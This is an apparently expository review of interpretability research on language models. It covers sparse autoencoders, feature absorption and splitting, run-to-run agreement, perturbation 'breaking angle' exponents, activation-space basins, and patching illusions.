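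Each latent in the near-random decoder could also have tilted a long way from its random start towards a real feature. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, nearly every feature direction is almost perpendicular to a given random start.

The probing result is harder to explain away, because a dictionary of random directions did as well as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. They present their findings as a criticism of the scores rather than a judgment of SAEs, but those scores were the main evidence that SAEs find a model's features.

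### Planted features

Researchers can measure recovery directly if they build the activations themselves. Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on sums of the active directions. They gave each SAE the correct numbers, 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which nobody knows for a real model.

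When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder column.

The researchers then varied the features' frequencies, from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, because latents in real SAEs also differ widely in how often they are active. All four types of SAE now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

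These percentages differ because some features are active much more often than others. At these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. PCA neglects rare features for the same reason.

The test is harder than a language model in one way, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had one active latent for every 7 to 29. TopK's result was still near-perfect, so the crowding didn't make recovery impossible. The test is easier in another way, because the planted features were independent of one another. Dependence between features in real text leads to errors that a better optimiser would not fix.

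### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

In 2025, Chanin and colleagues described a failure they call feature absorption. In a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues explain it as a specialised latent taking over a broader property.

A small example shows why sparsity encourages this. Suppose a model writes "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), each at strength 1. Every dog is an animal, so a token about a dog has the activation (1, 1), and a token about any other animal has the activation (1, 0). Of every 100 animal tokens, 10 are about dogs. Two dictionaries can describe all these activations perfectly:

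| Dictionary | Latents active for other animals | Latents active for dogs | Average number active | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Absorbed: (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The absorbed dictionary is sparser, whether we count active latents or add up their strengths as the L1 penalty does. A simple encoder can produce it, because the filter (1, −1) gives 0 for dogs and 1 for other animals, so the "animal" latent is inactive for dogs.

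A researcher who looked at the texts where the "animal" latent is active would find only animals, and would probably label it "animal". That label would be wrong for a tenth of the cases, because the latent is inactive for every dog. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive latent doesn't mean that the information is absent. The "dog" latent also appears to represent a single feature, but its decoder column is a mixture of "dog" and "animal", lying at 45°, halfway between the two.

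This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems, which require more varied combinations of features. The word "sidewalktree" became inefficient once a tree appeared alone, but every dog is an animal, so a latent that combines the two never becomes inefficient. A "dog" vector that includes the animal part might still be a good feature. That depends on whether later layers use "animal" separately, which we can't tell from the activations alone.

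A comparison of covariances would find the true "dog" direction here if the researcher chose the right texts. For example, the researcher could compare two sets of texts about animals, where half the texts in the first set and a tenth in the second are about dogs. "Animal" has the same strength throughout both sets, so only "dog" varies. Its variance is 0.25 in the first set and 0.09 in the second, and the difference between the covariance matrices lies exactly along (0, 1). The SAE fails because it also has to describe the constant part. However, to choose these texts, the researcher must already know to hold "animal" fixed.

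### Bigger dictionaries and split latents

The size of the dictionary also affects which units an SAE finds. Suppose every animal is either a dog or a cat, equally often, and the model represents "animal", "dog" and "cat" along three perpendicular directions. A dog token has the activation (1, 1, 0) and a cat token (1, 0, 1).

With one latent, the direction that minimises the reconstruction error is proportional to (2, 1, 1), an average animal. With two, the SAE can split this general latent into (1, 1, 0) for dogs and (1, 0, 1) for cats, and reconstruct every token with one active latent. With three, the SAE could learn "animal", "dog" and "cat" separately, but each token would then need two active latents, so sparsity favours the split version.

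The larger dictionary's latents aren't simpler than the smaller one's. The dog latent, (1, 1, 0), equals the average animal, (1, 0.5, 0.5), plus a direction for "dog rather than cat", (0, 0.5, −0.5). Neither size gives the model's own directions, and you can't tell from the reconstruction error which size is right. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about real SAEs.

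The extent of the problem in practice is less clear. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs of different sizes on embedding models, and most of the features in the smallest SAEs reappeared in every larger one. An average like (2, 1, 1) would not have reappeared, but a latent that had absorbed a more general feature could have reappeared at every size.

### Choosing how many latents may be active

The sparsity level can also cause an SAE to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that an SAE learns incorrect features when the number of active latents is wrong. Other work by Chanin and colleagues traces errors in narrow SAEs to correlated features.

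Suppose the feature "cooking" lies at 0° and the feature "list" at 90°, both at strength 1. Of every 100 tokens that contain at least one of them, 40 contain only "cooking", 40 contain only "list" and 20 contain both. Most tokens contain neither, so the two are positively correlated. Suppose also that we train a TopK SAE with two latents.

If the SAE can use only one latent per token, latents along the true directions miss one feature on each of the 20 tokens that contain both, for a total squared error of 20. The SAE can reduce this to 11.7 by tilting one latent to 22.5°, so that it represents both the "cooking" tokens and the combined tokens. The solution with the lowest error therefore includes a latent that mixes the two features.

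If the SAE is allowed to use two latents on every token, the true directions give a perfect reconstruction, but so do many other pairs, such as latents at −10° and 100°, and nothing favours the true ones. If the limit is instead set to the correct average of 1.2 active latents per token, only the true directions give a perfect reconstruction.

This effect can be strong, as in a simulation by Chen and colleagues with 128 planted features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 latents per input and 23.4% when it kept 50. Chen and colleagues' own method recovered every feature when its target frequencies covered the true ones, and 3.9% when they didn't. The frequencies of real features are unknown, so a researcher has to guess them, and the reconstruction error doesn't reveal a bad guess.

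### Do different runs agree?

If an SAE found a model's one true dictionary, training it again from another random starting point should give the same result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose reported that it does not.

Researchers disagree about how unstable SAEs are, partly because they compare different things. Nelson and colleagues report that Song and colleagues compared decoder directions and found TopK SAEs fairly stable, but that Paulo and Belrose showed two SAEs with the same dictionary can activate very different latents on the same data. In Nelson and colleagues' own simulation, SAEs with similar dictionaries likewise used them inconsistently until they had better encoders.

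Korznikov and colleagues observed that the training loss levelled off early, while the decoder columns were still close to their random starting directions. They suspect that SAEs reduce the error through many small adjustments instead of moving each latent to a new meaning. If so, each run's dictionary would keep traces of its own starting point, which could explain some of the instability on real activations.

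Nelson and colleagues distinguish agreement between runs, which they call statistical identifiability, from recovery of the true concepts, which they call structural identifiability. Researchers can measure agreement without knowing the true concepts, and Nelson and colleagues describe it as a prerequisite for recovery, since runs that disagree can't all have found the same true dictionary. But runs can disagree even when their latents match real features. If a model has far more features than the SAE has latents, two runs could each learn a different subset of them.

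Agreement between training runs is even weaker evidence that SAEs recover the true features. In the example with dogs and other animals, the absorbed dictionary is the sparsest exact description, so every well-trained SAE should find it. The runs would agree almost perfectly, but all of them would have an "animal" latent that doesn't fire on dogs. A better optimiser would make SAEs more stable here, but it wouldn't improve their accuracy. The true dictionary also fails Nelson and colleagues' requirement for varied data, because "dog" never occurs without "animal".

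### Known concepts in real models

Zhang and McCoy tested SAEs on a trained model's activations rather than on data with planted features. They used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The ground-truth concepts were pairs of a word and its position, such as "actor as subject". They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the sentence representations, and also supervised SAEs with an extra loss that aligned latents with these concepts.

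The quality score is the probability that a concept's latent is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it, so chance is 50%. The first three models in the table are embedding models, and the last three generate text.

| Model | Variance explained, unsupervised | Variance explained, supervised | Quality, unsupervised | Quality, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 98.0% | 96.8% | 72.5% | 100.0% |
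| EmbeddingGemma | 98.9% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.9% | 96.5% | 80.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.8% | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 98.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 99.5% |

For the language models, the unsupervised SAEs did nearly as well as the supervised ones, probably the best result for SAEs in any of these tests. For the embedding models, the gap was often much larger, and explained variance again did not reflect it. ModernBERT's unsupervised SAE reconstructed the activations slightly better than the supervised one, but its latents matched the concepts far less well.

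The sentences suit an SAE unusually well. They all have the same structure and cover only about 160 concepts. No concept is a special case of another, so the absorption in the dog example can't happen. The score also measures only how a latent ranks sentences, so a latent that mixed "actor as subject" with something weaker could still rank nearly every pair correctly.

Here, too, "ground truth" means the researchers' labels. Zhang and McCoy also built SAEs without training them, by computing each latent from a vector for the word and a vector for its position. These SAEs reached a quality of 95% to 100%, so the model's own units may be "actor" and "subject", with "actor as subject" as a compound of the two. We can't tell from a high score on "actor as subject" whether the model represents it as a single unit or as a compound.

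### Are the latents useful?

Another test of SAEs is whether they help with a task. If the latents were a model's real features, a classifier that used them should need fewer examples to learn a concept than one that used raw activations. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. The classifiers that used SAE latents didn't outperform those trained directly on the activations, even when examples were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong.

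Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so we should expect it to do worse. This explains the results with plentiful data better than those with scarce data. With few examples, the right units could have helped more than the lost information hurt, so the lack of an advantage there is stronger evidence against the idea that the latents are the right units.

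The results of such tests depend heavily on the baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe positive results for SAE classifiers compared with classifiers that used the last token's activation. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the classifier on raw activations combine information from all the tokens, the apparent advantage of SAE classifiers that also combined information from all the tokens shrank.

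Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared SAEs with a wide range of other methods, on both detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. They took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE latents for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which should have favoured the SAEs. For each concept, a language model wrote responses that expressed it, and the methods that needed training data had 144 labelled examples. The detection score is AUROC, and the steering score runs from 0 to 2. These are averages over two layers of each model:

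| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA on examples of the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

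The latents' descriptions caused much of the SAEs' poor performance in detecting concepts. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore usually contained a latent that tracked the concept, but this was often not the latent whose description named it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated descriptions tend to focus on single words and miss more abstract patterns. But a classifier that only counts words scores almost as well as the latents picked this way, so even these latents may track little more than which words appear in the text.

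Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The probe was a more extreme case, detecting concepts as well as the difference of means did but steering less than half as well. This fits the difference between filters and patterns, since a probe is only a filter. An SAE has both, with encoder rows as filters and decoder columns as patterns, so it should avoid this problem. However, a good encoder row doesn't guarantee that the matching decoder column is right.

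In response to these two evaluations, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority. Results since then have been mixed. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite several newer studies in which SAEs compare better with the baselines, especially when cost is taken into account. But Lamsiyah and colleagues report a 2026 comparison of ways to control which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers in, where steering with a difference of means scored 84.5 using raw activations and 42.3 using SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

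Latents that track the wrong thing can also make useful predictions. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE latents that predict when Gemma 3 models will answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. Many candidates depended on the format. The researchers scored each latent on how strongly it varied with the letter of the correct answer, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and surface properties of the text, and rejected latents that ranked too high on any of these.

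An earlier method, adapted for comparison, predicted errors well, but 95.5% of the latents it used failed this check. The check is strict. If the four scores were unrelated and the cut-off were the top fifth on each, 59% of all latents would fail, though that is still far below 95.5%. Changing the strength of the latents that passed seldom corrected a wrong answer.

### Latents that are active much of the time

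Some suspicious latents are not errors. SAEs are supposed to learn latents that are seldom active, but some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. It is hard to say what the texts that activate one of these dense latents have in common, and dense latents could easily be by-products of training.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents are just a quirk of training. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. So the dense latents reflect something in the model's activations.

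Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, including most of those that were active on more than 30% of tokens. An SAE latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to describe a feature that can be positive or negative. Counting latents therefore overstates the number of directions.

Sun and colleagues assigned functions to many of the dense latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Some raise or lower the scores of words that begin with a certain letter. For one, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with "R". One pair varies with the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction, and removing one of the pair's directions changes that uncertainty. Others lie almost entirely within the first few principal components, so an SAE can return the same high-variance directions as PCA.

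One group of latents doesn't seem to have a fixed meaning. They stay active over long stretches of text, and their apparent topic depends on the context. A pair of opposite latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such directions may track the current topic. If they are right, no single description could fit one of these latents, even if the latent's direction were exactly correct.

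The removal experiment identifies a space but not the individual directions within it. Sparsity does little to help find those directions, because dense features are often active together. When several features are always active, the activations don't lie on the lines and planes that identify sparse features. The opposite pairs suggest that an SAE learns particular lines, and some of those lines have clear functions. But for the dense latents without a known function, a rotated set of directions might describe the same space equally well.

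### Searching for concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the disappointing evaluations tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In both concept detection and steering, the researcher names the concept in advance, so labelled examples or a prompt can be enough. SAEs could be more useful for finding concepts the researcher hasn't already named.

One of their main examples is generating hypotheses about why readers click on some news headlines more than others. A researcher trains an SAE on the headlines to get a list of candidate concepts, such as protests, economic inequality or direct requests, then checks which ones predict clicks. Their other main example is work that uses closely related methods to list the concepts a language model represents while it adds two numbers or plans a line of poetry. A probe can't produce such a list, because training one requires labels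 for a concept chosen in advance.

This defence is reasonable, and it requires less of an SAE than recovering the true dictionary. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label headlines for protest by hand and test the idea without the SAE. The hypothesis can be true even if the latent is a mixture. It also doesn't matter here whether any model uses the concept, because the question is about readers.

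The second example depends more on recovering the model's features, because a claim about how a model adds numbers is a claim about the variables it uses. Absorption also affects which candidates are found, and checking those candidates can't fix that. If "animal" predicted clicks but an SAE had learned only separate latents for dogs, cats and horses, each latent would show a weaker effect on less data, and the general pattern might never become a candidate.

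## Can the model's own responses tell a feature from a mixture?

In the example with dogs and other animals, we couldn't tell from the activations whether later layers use "animal" separately. Every method that looks only at activations has this limit. Suppose two models have identical layers up to layer 10, and therefore identical activations there on every text. The later layers of the first model respond to "French" and "formal" separately, while those of the second respond only to the sum of the two. Principal components, covariance ratios, SAEs and probes at layer 10 would give the same directions for both models. If a true feature is a variable that the model uses, those directions can be right for at most one of them. To tell the models apart, we have to change an activation and see how the later layers respond.

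Covariances also leave out information that later layers respond to. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compares real activations with synthetic ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. No method that uses only means and covariances can distinguish the two sets, but the later layers treated them differently. Real activations usually grew somewhat longer as they passed through a block of layers, while synthetic ones often shrank. At the best layers, this change in length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.965 in the Qwen model, 0.983 in the Llama model and 0.997 in the OLMo model. The result doesn't show which missing property the layers respond to. Sparsity is one candidate, because normally distributed activations aren't sparse.

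### A second matrix, from gradients

The simplest way to measure a layer's response is with the Jacobian *J*, the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's activation with respect to the current layer's. Adding a small vector *v* to the current activation changes the next layer's by about *Jv*, and the squared length of that change is *v*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jv*. Averaging *J*ᵀ*J* over many inputs gives a matrix *G* that measures sensitivity along each direction, much as a covariance matrix measures variance.

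Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, combined the two kinds of information. Their method starts at the last layer and works backwards. At each layer, it drops directions with almost no variance, whitens the activations, and computes how the next layer's features respond to each remaining direction. It then keeps the directions with the largest responses, which are the eigenvectors of *G* in the whitened space. Translated back to the original space, each resulting pattern *y* satisfies

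*Gy* = λΣ^(−1)*y*.

This is the ratio method's equation, with *G* in place of the foreground covariance and Σ^(−1) in place of the background covariance. A direction scores highly if the activations vary a lot along it and the next layer is sensitive to it.

The new equation has the same problems with ties and superposition, and Bushnaq and colleagues assumed no superposition. On a small transformer trained to do modular addition and on an image classifier, their method found features that mattered more to the computation than principal components did. On two small language models, GPT2-small and Tinystories-1M, the features were no easier to interpret than principal components. The connections between features in neighbouring layers were sometimes sparser, but still dense. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form doesn't work on large language models. Superposition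 would explain the failure, but so would averaging *G* over many inputs if the model uses different features in different contexts.

### Pushing until the later layers react

Derivatives describe only the effects of very small pushes, and larger ones can reveal more. Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network which computes with features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them while preserving the signals. Such a network should then dampen a push along most directions but respond to one along a feature direction.

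If we rotate a language model's activation slightly, the activations in later layers barely change. They change sharply only when the rotation exceeds a certain angle. Researchers call this flat region an activation plateau. Mack and Turner had already used differences in sensitivity to search for directions in their 2024 method, MELBO ("mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors"). It looks for the direction at an early layer that most changes the activations at a later one. It needs no labels, and the directions it finds often steer the model in ways that people can interpret.

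Earlier perturbation experiments on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B compared single directions. A difference-of-means direction for a concept, such as English versus Mandarin, ended the plateau at a much smaller angle than a random direction did. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones.

High sensitivity to a direction isn't enough to identify it as a feature. Even a linear layer responds more to some directions than to others, and the direction it responds to most can be a mixture of features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore compared pairs of directions with mixtures of the same two directions.

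They started from 30 five-token snippets of web text and took the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. They rotated each activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and ran the rest of the model. They then measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer had moved from its usual value, and took the median over the 30 snippets. The breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this median distance crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum distance for the less responsive direction, so that both would reach it.

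Next, they made the two directions perpendicular and measured the breaking angle α for a range of blends. The blend angle φ is 0° for the first direction alone, 90° for the second alone and 45° for an even blend. With α₁ and α₂ as the breaking angles of the two pure directions, they fitted the exponent *p* in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^*p* + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^*p* = 1.

Suppose both pure directions break the plateau at 20°. If *p* = 2, every blend also breaks it at 20°, so the angle doesn't distinguish the pure directions from blends. If *p* = 2.42, the even blend breaks it at 21.3°. As *p* grows without bound, that angle approaches 28.9°. In that limit, the later layers react only when the push along one of the two pure directions is large enough by itself.

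The dividing line is an exponent of 2 because the response then depends on a quadratic form, *v*ᵀ*Av* for some symmetric matrix *A*, as in the calculation with derivatives. A quadratic form can't give every feature a stronger response than every mixture. If the eigenvalues of *A* are equal, every direction gets the same response. If they differ, some mixture of highly sensitive features gets a stronger response than the least sensitive feature. An exponent above 2 removes this restriction, just as non-Gaussian data removes the rotation ambiguity in ICA.

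### The exponents

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested six kinds of direction, three of them candidate features and three controls. The candidates were differences of means for 33 concepts (14 contrasts such as gender and wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages), MELBO directions, and the decoder columns of the 33 SAE latents most active on web text. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula, gives how much further, measured by sin α, an even blend has to go than two equally sensitive pure directions.

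| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean *p* | 95% confidence interval | Extra push for an even blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences of randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The candidate features all have a mean above 2, and the controls are all close to 2. The evidence is weakest for MELBO, whose interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the controls' intervals. The effect is small even for differences of means, where the even blend needs only about 6% more push.

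The fourth row is the most important control. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built these directions the same way as the concept directions, by averaging 30 differences between activations, but they paired the activations at random. The difference between two independent activations has covariance 2Σ, so the average of 30 such differences has covariance Σ/15. These directions therefore tend to lie where real activations vary most, unlike directions drawn uniformly at random. If the later layers responded differently to any direction along which activations vary a lot, the randomly paired differences should also have had exponents well above 2. Their mean exponent was 2.05, which suggests that the concept matters.

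The SAE result is compatible with the earlier experiments, where SAE directions behaved like random ones. The exponent doesn't depend on how sensitive each pure direction is, because the formula divides by that direction's own breaking angle. A latent could have a large breaking angle that is still smaller than those of its blends.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same result for differences of means in all five other models they tested, which came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families and had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The result also held when they changed the layers, the threshold, the text source, the perturbation method and the response measure. Throughout, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. They tested SAE latents only in Gemma-2-9B. When they gradually rotated 40 pairs of concept directions towards random ones, the typical exponent fell steadily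 from about 2.4 to 2.0.

They also ran the test on a small artificial network whose true features they knew. Vaintrob (2026) designed the network to remove noise from inputs with two active features. It has 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the directions rotated away from them. It was 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones, roughly the same as for differences of means in language models.

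Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the exponents in language models may be low because the candidate directions only approximate the true features. That is possible, but we can't infer a cosine of 0.8 from the match with the artificial network, because that network has only two layers, its features are either on or off, and its only task is to remove noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim themselves put little weight on its specific values. The simulation mainly shows that the measurement works when error correction is present.

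### A mixture can still pass

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim considered searching for features by maximising the exponent. In preliminary experiments, which they haven't published in detail, the search found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

Their own model of the response suggests one reason. It assumes that the response to a push *v* depends on

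*w*₁|*f*₁ᵀ*v*|^*p* + *w*₂|*f*₂ᵀ*v*|^*p* + …,

where each *f* is a feature direction of length one and each *w* is the model's sensitivity to that feature. Suppose the features are perpendicular and equally sensitive, and *p* = 2.42. If we test "cat" against "car", we get 2.42. If we test "cat+car" against "cat−car", the pure features are now the even blends, and they break the plateau sooner than the directions we started from. The fitted exponent is then about 1.7, which correctly suggests that we chose the wrong axes.

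But if we test "cat+car" against "gender", the exponent is again 2.42. The mixture needs 6.2% more push than "cat" alone, but the formula divides by the mixture's own breaking angle, which cancels this difference. The same happens whenever the two directions have no features in common, however many features each contains. Random directions get an exponent of 2 because each contains a little of almost every feature, so any two of them share features.

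A pair of concept directions with an exponent of 2.42 could therefore consist of two features or of two small groups of features. The "wealth" direction, for example, might combine features for poverty, hunger and homelessness. The breaking angle of a single direction can't distinguish these cases either. On one of the measures that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, sensitivity varied between directions by a factor of up to 70, so a 6% difference would be impossible to recognise without already knowing the pure features.

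The six kinds of direction did not include covariance-ratio eigenvectors. In their later study of how layers respond, Finlayson and colleagues also steer along differences of means. We can't infer how ratio eigenvectors would do from the low exponents for PCA and randomly paired differences, because those controls use the covariance of a single set of text.

The example with "cat" and "car" suggests testing these directions by pushing along the pattern Σ_B*w* rather than the filter *w*, and comparing patterns from the same calculation with each other, since these are the most likely to share features. An exponent below 2 would be evidence that the two patterns are mixtures of the same features. If two features have the same variance ratio, sweeping through the plane between their patterns could show where the pure features lie, because the breaking angle should be smallest there.

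However, the published procedure excludes pairs of directions with a cosine of 0.1 or more, because making them perpendicular would change them too much. This removed 210 of the 528 possible pairs of concept directions. Patterns for closely related features, such as French grammar and French place names, could easily have a cosine that high.

### Other reasons for a plateau

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may not come from error correction. Training might make a network robust to small changes. Alternatively, real activations might lie on a curved surface, and later layers might push nearby points back onto it without using fixed feature directions. Another possible source of robustness is that layers partly correct the output of the layer just before them, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found in five of seven families of open models.

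Finlayson and colleagues present evidence that activation space is organized into regions. They moved activations around circles and measured where a block of layers spread nearby points apart and where it drew them together. Two real activations usually lay in separate basins, where the layers draw points together, with a barrier between them, where the layers spread points apart. Two synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance usually shared one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996.

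Along steering directions in Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals lay in one basin and activations from compliant answers in another. Moving only the activation of an answer's first token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. English, Chinese and Greek also had separate basins, and the English basin was the largest.

To test whether the basins matter, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the next basin. On web text held out from tuning, the model's most likely next token was in Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The share of tokens in other scripts fell from 8.2% to 6.6%. The gains are modest but statistically significant.

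If steering works by moving activations into the right basin, many directions could work, including mixtures that lead to the same basin. Successful steering would then be even weaker evidence for a single feature. But basins alone don't explain the exponents. Any account of plateaus based on general robustness also has to explain why blends of two concept directions need a larger push than the pure directions, while blends of two randomly paired differences don't.

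### Dormant directions

Error-correction tests measure what would happen if an activation moved along a direction, but the activation may never move that way on ordinary text. MELBO looks only for a large effect, so it could easily find a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Activation patching seems to avoid this problem, because it takes the size of the push from real inputs. To patch a direction *v* of length one, a researcher runs the model on input B but replaces the reading along *v* with the reading from input A:

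patched activation = *x*_B + (*v*ᵀ*x*_A − *v*ᵀ*x*_B)*v*.

If the output changes to what the model would give for A, the direction seems to contain the property that distinguishes the two inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues ran this general kind of test when they made swaps between paraphrases and unrelated sentences.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a mixture can pass this test even when neither of its parts does. A patch along *v* can succeed only if the reading along *v* differs between the inputs and a change along *v* can affect the output. They point out that these two properties can come from unrelated directions.

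Suppose the readings along one direction differ by 4 between inputs A and B, but no later part of the model uses that direction, so it is disconnected. A second, perpendicular direction is dormant, meaning that it can change the output but has the same reading for both inputs. Patching either one alone has no effect, because later layers don't use the disconnected direction and there is no difference to copy along the dormant one. Now let *v* be the sum of the two, divided by √2 so that its length is one. The readings along *v* differ by 4/√2, so patching *v* moves the activation by 2 along each of the two directions. The movement along the dormant direction changes the output, even though A and B have the same reading along it.

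Makelov and colleagues found real cases of this illusion in feed-forward layers, which expand an activation into a longer hidden vector and then map it back with an output matrix. Many directions in the hidden vector are disconnected because they have no effect on the matrix's output. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. A search for effective patches found a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions, but earlier work had found that the layer containing it contributed almost nothing to the task. The illusion also appeared when they tested how a model recalls facts.

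Such a case might also be explained by two directions in the layer that both carry the property but whose effects on the output normally cancel, with the patch disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but think it is unlikely in general, because their results suggest that almost every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model contains a direction that passes the test. It would be strange if all of those layers represented the property and then cancelled its effect.

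In feed-forward layers, a researcher can check for the illusion directly by computing which directions the output matrix ignores, removing that part of *v*, and repeating the patch with what remains. In the example, only the dormant direction would remain, and the effect would vanish. Makelov and colleagues say that patches to the main activations that pass from layer to layer are less prone to the illusion. In the same task with names, they found a direction in those activations that did seem to encode position, and they confirmed its role by examining the parts of the model that write and read it.

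A covariance comparison measures only how activations vary, so it can return a disconnected direction, which is one half of the illusion. The other half, a dormant direction, can come from a search for large effects, which doesn't account for how activations normally vary. A ratio eigenvector with a high exponent would have evidence from both variation and effects, but it could still combine a disconnected part with a dormant one.

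### Identifying concepts from behaviour

The model's outputs can also supply the conditions that make features identifiable. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look for the concepts that have to change for a model to behave differently. In their example, a model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, regardless of gender. For middle-income occupations such as accountancy, it is more likely to answer yes for men than for women. This gives four classes of behaviour, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

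The method first learns a small set of readings from the model's activations that predict the class of behaviour. It assumes that the log-probabilities of the classes depend linearly on the concepts, up to a shared constant. Under this assumption, accurate prediction determines the concepts only up to an affine transformation, so each reading may still be a mixture of the concepts plus a constant.

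A second assumption removes the mixtures. For every concept, some pair of classes must differ only in that concept. In the example, the two middle-income classes differ only in gender, while the high-income class and either middle-income class can differ only in occupation. The training therefore encourages examples from different classes to differ in a single reading. Goyal and colleagues prove that this identifies the concepts up to order and scale. This resembles the case where only one feature's variance changes between two sets of text, except that the model's behaviour defines the sets.

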